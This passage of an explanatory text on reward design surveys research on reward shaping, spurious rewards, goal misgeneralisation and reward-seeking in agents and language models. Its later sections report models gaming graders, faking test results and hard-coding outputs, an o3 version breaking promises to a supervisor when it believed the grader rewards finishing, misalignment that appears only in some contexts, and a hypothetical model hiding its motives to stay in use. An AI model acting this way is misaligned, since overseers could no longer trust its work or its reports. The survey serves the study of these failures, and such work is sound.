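The same method works for a language model. An expert writes good answers to a few dozen prompts, and the designer scores those answers with the grader. If the trained model's padded answers score higher than the expert's, the grader is wrong.

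Another option is to test a smaller version of the task, such as a corridor of five squares, in which the robot soon reaches the hatch by chance. If it still learns to do something else, the designer can inspect every step. Success in the small version proves less, because the same reward may fail in a larger one. For example, a bonus of 0.01 per checkpoint visit was harmless when the hatch was five steps away but led to circling when it was 80 steps away.

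If the designer knows the dynamics and the task has a manageable number of states, she can skip learning and compute the best policy. Value iteration repeats the following update for every state and action until the numbers stop changing:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here *P* is the probability of each next state. The update uses exact averages where Q-learning uses single steps, so the answer doesn't depend on exploration or luck. If the computed policy is one she doesn't want, the reward is wrong. This check also covers policies she hasn't thought of, and would have revealed the circling even while the robot was still sitting at the dock. It works for a single reward, but with a utility threshold she would have to compare whole policies, as in Space Traders.

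### Check the learner one change at a time

When the intended policy scores higher, the designer still has to find out what is wrong with the learner. She can try the following changes, undoing each before trying the next.

1. She trains more copies with different random seeds. If a set-up works half the time, three runs will all fail one time in eight. If some runs find the intended policy, the reward can lead there and the learner is merely unreliable.
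2. She lets the learning rate (the step size) shrink during training. If the agent still fails, as it did under the original Space Traders reward, noisy estimates aren't the cause.
3. She increases exploration, either by raising the share of random actions or by starting some episodes close to the goal. An agent that succeeds only from nearby starts probably never reached the goal from further away.
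4. She adds information to the state description, such as the last action or what the agent has already collected.
5. She tries another algorithm. If she tuned the reward to the first one, a failure with the second may reflect that overfitting.

Changing several things at once may fix the problem without showing what caused it, and two changes can cancel each other out. For example, more exploration helps an agent find the goal but makes it fail more often on the way there.

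The designer can also start training from the intended policy, if they have it. If the agent keeps to it, the learner can represent and maintain the right behaviour but has trouble finding it. If the agent drifts to a policy with a lower return, more exploration probably won't help, and the value estimates or the state description are the first things to check.

Comparisons between rewards need the same care. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) compared thousands of rewards, scoring each at its best combination of step size and exploration rate on a coarse grid. This kept a reward from scoring worse just because the learner's settings suited other rewards better.

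### Repair a weak learner through the reward

Sometimes the designer knows the learner is at fault but can't replace it, because the robot's computer is too slow or a better sensor costs too much. Changing the reward may then be the best fix available, even though the original reward was correct.

Singh and colleagues defined the search for such a reward, which later work calls the optimal reward problem. Their version comes from evolution. Natural selection judges an animal by its offspring, but the animal learns from things like hunger and curiosity. In the designer's case, the best reward is

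$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(h)\,\big], \qquad h \sim \langle A_R, M\rangle$$

The history *h* is everything that happens when agent *A*, learning from reward *R*, acts in environment *M*. *U* is the designer's score for that history, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards she is willing to consider. The best reward depends on the agent's limits because the agent is part of the definition of "best". If 𝓡 includes the designer's own objective, the best reward can't do worse than using that objective as the reward.

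One of their experiments used Hungry Thirsty, where the designer's score is the number of steps, out of a lifetime of 75,000, on which the agent isn't hungry. The best of 3,240 rewards gave −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.05 for being both. Drinking earns nothing under the designer's score, yet every reward that beat the best food-only reward penalised thirst. The best thirst penalty was 0.04, and some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

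In a second task, food came in boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening a box less unpleasant than ordinary hunger, so the agent practised opening boxes while they were still empty and was ready when the food appeared.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, linked the benefit to particular limits of the agent. In their clearest experiment, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

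The bird can observe where it is and whether it is hungry, but it can't see the worm until it stands on the same square. It also doesn't remember which corridors it has just found empty. It learns a model of the environment and plans with no limit on how far ahead it looks, but it treats each observation as the full state, so its model can't predict where the worm will be.

The researchers searched for a reward with two parts. One was for eating, and the other was for recency:

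$$R = \beta_E \times [\text{has just eaten}] + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. An action it last took two steps ago earns half the recency reward, and one it last took ten steps ago earns nine-tenths. The results are averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms per 1,000 steps |
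|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0086 |
| Random actions | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 74.5 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm may be | – | – | 115.3 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird averaged fewer than two worms per run, far worse than an agent acting at random, probably because it kept repeating plans from a wrong model. With the recency reward, it visited corridors it hadn't been to lately, roughly as a bird with a memory would.

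The last row supports repairing the learner where possible. With the new reward, the agent achieved about 65 per cent as much as the agent with a suitable memory. The designer could get the rest only by changing what the agent keeps track of.

The two-policy test needs care with a reward like this. Eating has a small weight in it, so a policy that scores well isn't necessarily the one that eats most. The designer chose the reward for the behaviour it produces in this particular bird, so she has to judge the result by the number of worms the bird eats.

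Other limits gave similar results. In one grid, the bird couldn't tell two dark squares apart. Under the designer's reward, it kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. A reward that penalised areas where the bird's model was poor made it take the long way round. This raised its score from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. The same reward worked well in a second grid, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm.

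How much a compensating reward helps depends on how severe the learner's limit is. When the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead, a recency reward helped at intermediate planning depths. With no planning, no reward made any difference. At a depth of eight steps, the bird could always plan its way to the worm, and the designer's own reward was the best. A reward that compensates for a limit may therefore become useless once the learner no longer has that limit.

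Sometimes changing the reward helps more than improving the learner. Sorg and colleagues also tested Acrobot, in which an agent swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line. They varied how finely the learner divided up positions and speeds, and added a reward for the height of the tip. The height reward helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and at many resolutions it helped more than tuning the resolution further.

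### Count the cost of finding the reward

A good reward may exist but take too much training to find. Trying 3,240 rewards for one lifetime of 75,000 steps each takes 243 million steps, not counting repeat runs to average out luck. Running that many steps is easy in a small simulation but impossible with a hospital robot.

*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes weak from strong mitigation. Weak mitigation means that some reward makes the limited agent do better than the designer's objective would, however hard that reward is to find. Strong mitigation means that the agent still does better when the computing time used to search for the reward is counted. To make the comparison fair, both agents get the same computing time per decision. One uses all of it to plan with the designer's objective, while the other uses part of it to search for a better reward as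 it acts.

In a grid with a worm-like food worth 1 and a permanent supply worth 0.01, searching for a reward was worthwhile when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it was better to plan further ahead, and the ordinary planner was already optimal at a depth of 11 steps. The time threshold depends on the task and the planner. It was about 8 milliseconds in a larger grid with a different planner and a correct model.

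Each agent also played the board game Othello, with 30,000 games per trial against a fixed opponent. At one setting, searching for a reward nearly doubled the time per decision. The search was still worthwhile because an agent with a learned reward and shallower planning beat an ordinary agent that used the same total time.

The method failed in some tests. In a taxi task, an agent that had to choose a single reward did poorly because different stages of the trip needed different rewards. An agent that chose its reward according to the state did well when it had a correct model of the task, but not when it also had to learn the model.

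These figures include only computing time. If every candidate reward requires a new training run on a physical robot, the designer should probably improve the learner first, unless she can reuse the reward long enough to justify those runs. Bratman and colleagues note that reuse can make even a resource-intensive search practical.

### Behaviour the agent never tries

An agent can learn from a reward only if it sometimes does what the reward pays for. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

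$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The size of the reward doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the robot has to guess a four-digit door code, so each attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance of success. Its chance of opening the door within 1,000 attempts is 9.5 per cent, whether the reward for doing so is 1 or 1,000. A reward for each correct digit helps, because the robot then needs about ten guesses per digit instead of about 10,000 for the whole code. So a new reward can overcome this limit if it rewards something the agent already does occasionally.

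In GRPO, the reward gives the model no signal when every response in a group fails. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than one in 100 groups of eight responses will give a useful signal. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that the model often learns least from the problems where it has the most room to improve.

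### Whether training extends the starting model

The table is also relevant to a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds to a language model. Researchers commonly measure pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model can improve at pass@1 while getting worse at pass@256.

Suppose the starting model solves problem A on 30 per cent of attempts and problem B on 2 per cent. After training, it solves A on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16 to 45 per cent, but its expected pass@256 has dropped from nearly 100 per cent to 50. Training has made the model more reliable on A but removed its occasional solutions to B.

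A 2025 study by Yue and others found that pass@1 rose in standard training while pass@*k* at large *k* stayed flat or fell. Cai and colleagues discuss this finding. In their own tests with five starting models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points.

They then added a little teaching. In each of three rounds, they found 10 problems that the model could solve only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it had failed to solve in 256. The model trained on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the starting models. The teacher's solutions supplied the extra information, and the reward could then reinforce methods that the model had begun to use.

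In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where training changes a model's answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. The choices differed at about 4 per cent of positions, and replacing the tokens there recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain.

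This suggests that training mostly changed a few decisions, and that the model could already write the rest. But those decisions had large effects, since each borrowed token changes what the untrained model writes next, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as its usual ones. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent, so training had also reduced the variety of the model's answers.

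This evidence doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can't teach new abilities. Zhang and colleagues describe the question as still under debate, and Cai and colleagues cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve. Pass@256 is also an imperfect measure of reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem at least once in 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. Cai and colleagues cite other studies that check the reasoning as well as the answer and reach more optimistic conclusions.

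The choice of starting model can matter more than any detail of the reward. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained successive saved versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, on generated arithmetic problems. Two versions started at 3.5 per cent accuracy. With the same reward for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best from the other 55 per cent. A designer who saw only the 8.5 per cent result could easily have blamed the reward.

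### When random rewards raise the score

A rise in a language model's score doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
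|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| An answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Other model families responded differently. Llama and OLMo models usually gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code in its answers, even though it could not run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and those were right 60.9 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6 per cent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4 per cent, whereas the same sentence lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

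It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen an existing habit. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards encourage and discourage each kind of answer equally on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one update may change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This may favour what the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared and results varied widely between seeds.

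Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and found the opposite. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also found that clipping affected no more than 0.2 per cent of tokens, and calculated that its effect was too small to guide learning. They argue that stronger models gain more from random rewards because the rewards mislabel fewer wrong answers as right.

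Their calculation better explains why training is steadier when most answers are already right than why the model improves. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, a perfect reward gives the correct ones a total push of 3. Random rewards reduce that push by an average of 3, so on average nothing pushes the model towards correct answers.

A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama on MATH-500, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the evidence for contamination. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds that random rewards gave only marginal gains on LiveMathBench,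 a newer test. The model improved on the same LiveMathBench questions under correct, wrong and random rewards, which suggests that it had learned to present its answers better.

Chen and colleagues reply that random rewards also helped a Llama model. But they chose a version trained on another model's answers, and they say that both its base model and the model that supplied the answers showed contamination on MATH-500. Mao and colleagues offer a stronger counterexample, because they generated their own arithmetic problems. Early in OLMo 2's original training, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. Near the end of the main stage, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. Shortly after training moved on to more carefully selected data, random rewards added 26.8 points.

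In a further test, two versions of the model received exactly the same stored answers and the same random rewards. The later version gained an average of 13.7 points from one set of answers, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version. Because the same answers earned rewards in both cases, the difference has to come from the model that was learning.

However, the large gains were unreliable. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average ended between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. Across the 12 saved versions from that later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. A designer who keeps the best of several random-reward runs uses the correct answers to choose it, so the average is the fairer figure.

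Contamination explains much of the Qwen result on MATH-500, but not the gains on newly generated problems. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. The studies agree that the starting model largely determines whether a meaningless reward appears to work.

A designer can guard against this by training a second copy with random rewards and otherwise identical settings, using several seeds for each. The difference between the two averages is the gain she can credit to her reward. She should also try better prompts on the model before training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a meaningless prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that claims of improved reasoning should at least beat what prompting achieves without training.

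The comparison is most informative when run on another model family and on problems newer than the model. Shao and colleagues tested on AIME 2025, which is newer than the training data of all their models. They found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

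## Test the learned policy in situations the reward did not cover

A policy can earn the highest possible reward in training and still do the wrong thing afterwards. The two-policy test won't detect this if the intended policy and an unintended one act alike in every training situation, because they then earn the same reward under any reward function. To find out which one the agent has learned, the designer has to test it in situations where the two policies act differently.

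### Two policies with the same score

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels, to test how well trained agents generalise. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

One agent might learn to get the coin and another to go to the end of the level. In these levels, both take the same actions, so their visit counts are equal and they have the same value under every reward function. Raising the coin's value from 10 to 100 multiplies both returns by ten. A potential that rises towards the coin also rises towards the end. A penalty for missing the coin would never apply, because an agent that reaches the end always gets it. A different reward may affect which policy the learner finds, but the designer can't tell from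 the returns which one it found.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. If a training environment fits more than one goal, the agent may learn the wrong one.

Moving the coin in some training levels does give the policies different returns. Suppose an agent heading for the end picks up a randomly placed coin 55.5 per cent of the time, the rate *CoinRun* (2023) reports for a baseline agent. If a coin is worth 1 and the agents make no other mistakes, their average returns are as follows.

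| Levels with a random coin | "Get the coin" | "Go to the end" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.991 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.956 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.555 |

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) counts the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. By that standard, a designer who always puts the coin at the end has specified the task incompletely, even if her reward is correct.

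### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. This kind of failure, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation. When 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin far less often.

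A success rate can hide the problem unless it is compared with a baseline. In the 2023 follow-up, the agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, only slightly above the baseline of 55.50 per cent. It mostly collected the coin by running into it on its way elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what their agent had learned instead. They let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. So it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Yet its value estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent's actions and its value estimates corresponded to two different wrong targets, so a designer can't rely on the estimates to predict what the policy will do.

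In a maze task, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. Varying the cheese's position slightly during training didn't prevent this, and the agent relied on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. It is debatable whether this was a mistake, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

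Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found similar failures elsewhere. In one game, the agent received +1 for collecting an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. Shields protected the agent but gave no reward. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed all the monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't make this mistake.

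A second agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent still followed it and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. The agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop.

After the situation changes, scoring the agent with the original reward can distinguish these failures from exploited bonuses. An agent that runs past the coin scores badly, while a boat that circles to collect points scores well under its reward as written.

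Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. The examples show that it can happen, but they are little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### How much variation is enough

A few varied levels may not be enough, because training rarely finds the exact best policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows this for returns between 0 and 1, when training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible. An agent can fail every level that separates the two goals and still count as fully trained if the share of such levels is at most ε. With ε = 0.02, it could ignore the intended goal in one level out of 50.

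In their experiments, agents in two of three grid tasks pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the training levels separated it from the right one. In the third task, 1 per cent was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then had a second program choose the training levels by the agent's regret, meaning the best achievable return minus the agent's own. An agent that heads for an empty corner when the cheese is elsewhere has high regret, so the program selects more such levels. In a task like the cheese maze, every version of this method produced the right behaviour when 1 per cent of the original levels separated the goals. The most advanced version worked well in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

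That version computed the best achievable return for each level exactly, which designers usually can't do. When the method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than random sampling in the hardest task. The method also needs the reward to be correct in the rare levels, which designers are least likely to have checked.

Earlier training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve trained on a single target, and the other 96 trained on one target and then another. The researchers offered every agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, as a single score for each object correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90 per cent of the pairs not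 used to calculate the scores.

Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target didn't have. When both targets had the same colour, the second stage strengthened the preference for that colour, and the agent learned less about the new shape. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same reward and still choose differently between new objects.

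Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than on colour, but the agent that chose the yellow gem relied on colour, so a designer can't safely assume which feature her learner will use.

### Whether agents pursue reward

Researchers also disagree about whether a trained agent pursues reward itself. The answer matters because motivations that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can have radically different results after deployment, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out.

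Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why training might produce an agent that pursues reward. A coding model could learn a separate habit for each kind of task, but it would have no habit for a new kind. A model that works out what the grader will reward, and does that, can score well on new tasks too, so training on many different tasks should favour it. It also has an advantage whenever the grader is wrong, because it passes a test that requires an incorrect output, while a model that follows the designer's intentions fails. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal, which an agent can pursue without reasoning about any further purpose.

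Alex Turner takes the opposing view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens the computations behind that action, which were about rubbish and bins. Selecting agents for high reward also selects them for everything that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object in training, an agent that goes to red objects is as likely to be selected as one that pursues reward. Turner notes that evolution selected people for passing on their genes but didn't make that their goal.

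Turner also argues that a robot with the goal of tidying would have a reason not to press its own reward button, because the resulting update would make it press buttons instead of tidying. Similarly, *Reward Function Design* notes that many people avoid an addictive drug that their brains would find highly rewarding, because they judge the plan to take it by values they have already learned.

Both arguments have limits. Mallen and Shlegeris treat reward-seeking as one of several possible results, and accept that a mixture of narrower motives could score just as well if training uses only a few kinds of reward. Turner's essay is about agents that learn without a model of their environment, and he says he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

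That last case weakens his argument, because a language model has usually been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about what the grader will check and then receives a reward, the process Turner describes would strengthen that reasoning. The two views are therefore closer than they seem, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how often a model thinks about reward before receiving it.

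Both views predict that exploits become more common once they have earned a reward, so catching a model exploiting a faulty test doesn't show which view is right. Situations that separate reward from what usually accompanies it are more informative, provided the agent can notice the difference. The agent that followed its partner from one wrong sphere to the next could observe its reward falling, so it was evidently not pursuing reward. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer a model high reward for something harmful or useless. A model that pursues reward should accept. A refusal is harder to interpret, since a model whose goal is to remain in use might refuse in order to hide its motives.

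### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested language models by changing the models' beliefs about what graders reward. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents didn't describe how AI models respond to the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers chose training over stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model may recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

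Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
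| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewards finishing, and the late version's odds rose by a factor of 68. A general drive to finish tasks can't explain this, because the late version usually left the task unfinished when it believed that honesty would earn the reward.

The team ran a similar comparison on 14 coding tests with harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the grader's influence grew over the training run, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

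Højmark and colleagues also ran a basic check of the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model act on its beliefs about the grader. They nearly meet Turner's criterion that an agent reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing it without reward. But the researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, which may account for some of the kept promises. A model might also please its grader as a means to some other end, and this test can't rule that out. The o3 results come from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests.

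### The same answers with different instructions

A model that learns to exploit its grader may also behave differently in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which training on open exploitation of graders increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Exploitation can also depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an Anthropic model that sought to exploit rewards in coding but behaved as intended in chat, so a designer who tested it only in chat would have missed the problem.

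Changing the training instructions can partly prevent this spread, even if the grader stays the same. Suppose the instructions ask for a working program, but the grader also accepts code that fakes the test result. A model that earns its reward by faking learns to disobey. If the instructions ask for a faked result, the model is following them when it writes the same code, and it may not carry the habit over to prompts that ask for something else. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

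In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers it is given and receives no reward. They changed only the instructions that came before the training answers.

Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on programs that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. They added an instruction to the training prompts asking for such programs, then tested the model with ordinary prompts. It wrote more correct programs and fewer hard-coded ones than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems than it had before training.

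The content of the instruction matters, because four instructions unrelated to faking worked much worse. If any unusual sentence could have had this effect by tying the habit to the training prompts, those four should have worked about as well.

The exact wording of a training instruction can also affect what a model learns. In another experiment, a small model was trained on conversations in which the user's solution to a mathematics problem was always right, and it started agreeing with wrong solutions too. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the solution was correct reduced this, but the instruction was far less effective when "behave" was changed to "respond".

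The designer can screen instructions by measuring how strongly each one produces the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five cases, this measure correlated with how well the instruction worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the screening failed because the untrained model didn't follow instructions.

Designers should be cautious about applying these results to reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues suggest a reinforcement learning version in which the model answers ordinary prompts and is then trained as if those prompts had asked for the exploit, but they did not test it.

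*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the more general objection that common remedies can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it, so that it appears only in particular contexts. GPT-4.1 models trained with such instructions still misbehaved under some system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. This is compatible with the earlier successes, because a model can behave well under a neutral prompt and badly under one that resembles its training, so the designer has to test both kinds of prompt.

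Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes a more speculative approach. Before reinforcement learning starts, developers would give the model a relatively harmless motive for exploiting errors in the reward. If the model then exploits an error, training might strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one.

### A test before deployment

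Suppose the hospital robot trained only in corridors where the hatch was at the far end, beneath a green sign. Before using it elsewhere, the designer can test it in five steps.

1. She lists the features that always accompanied reward, such as the hatch's position, the sign and the length of the corridor. For a language model, the list includes the wording of the instructions and any hints that a grader is present.
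2. She changes these features one at a time, then in combination. If she moves the hatch halfway along the corridor and leaves the sign at the end, the robot's route will show which of them it follows.
3. She counts parcels delivered, which is what the hospital wants, and compares the result with that of a simple policy that ignores the hatch.
4. She runs enough trials. Even if the robot never fails in 100 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).
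5. She applies the original reward to any failed trips.

She should change the reward if the failed trips score well, and the training situations if they score badly and the robot drove competently to the wrong place. The obvious remedy in the second case is to move the hatch in some of the training corridors, and the experiments suggest starting with between 1 and 10 per cent of them. She should keep some kinds of variation out of training so that she can still test the robot on something new. If the robot simply gets stuck, the problem is a loss of skill rather than a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues saw this when they turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down and it stopped doing anything coherent.

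When a language model is trained with a flawed grader, the best option is to correct the grader. If that is too difficult or expensive, the designer can change the training instructions to match what the grader rewards. She should then test the model with ordinary instructions and a range of system prompts, including some that resemble the training prompts.

No designer can foresee every change. One safeguard that Shah and colleagues discuss is to train several models that all do well in training and ask a person to decide whenever the models disagree. If one of the robot's trained policies heads for the hatch and another for the green sign, the robot would stop and call a porter. However, it may call too often, and if every policy has learned to follow the sign, it won't call at all.
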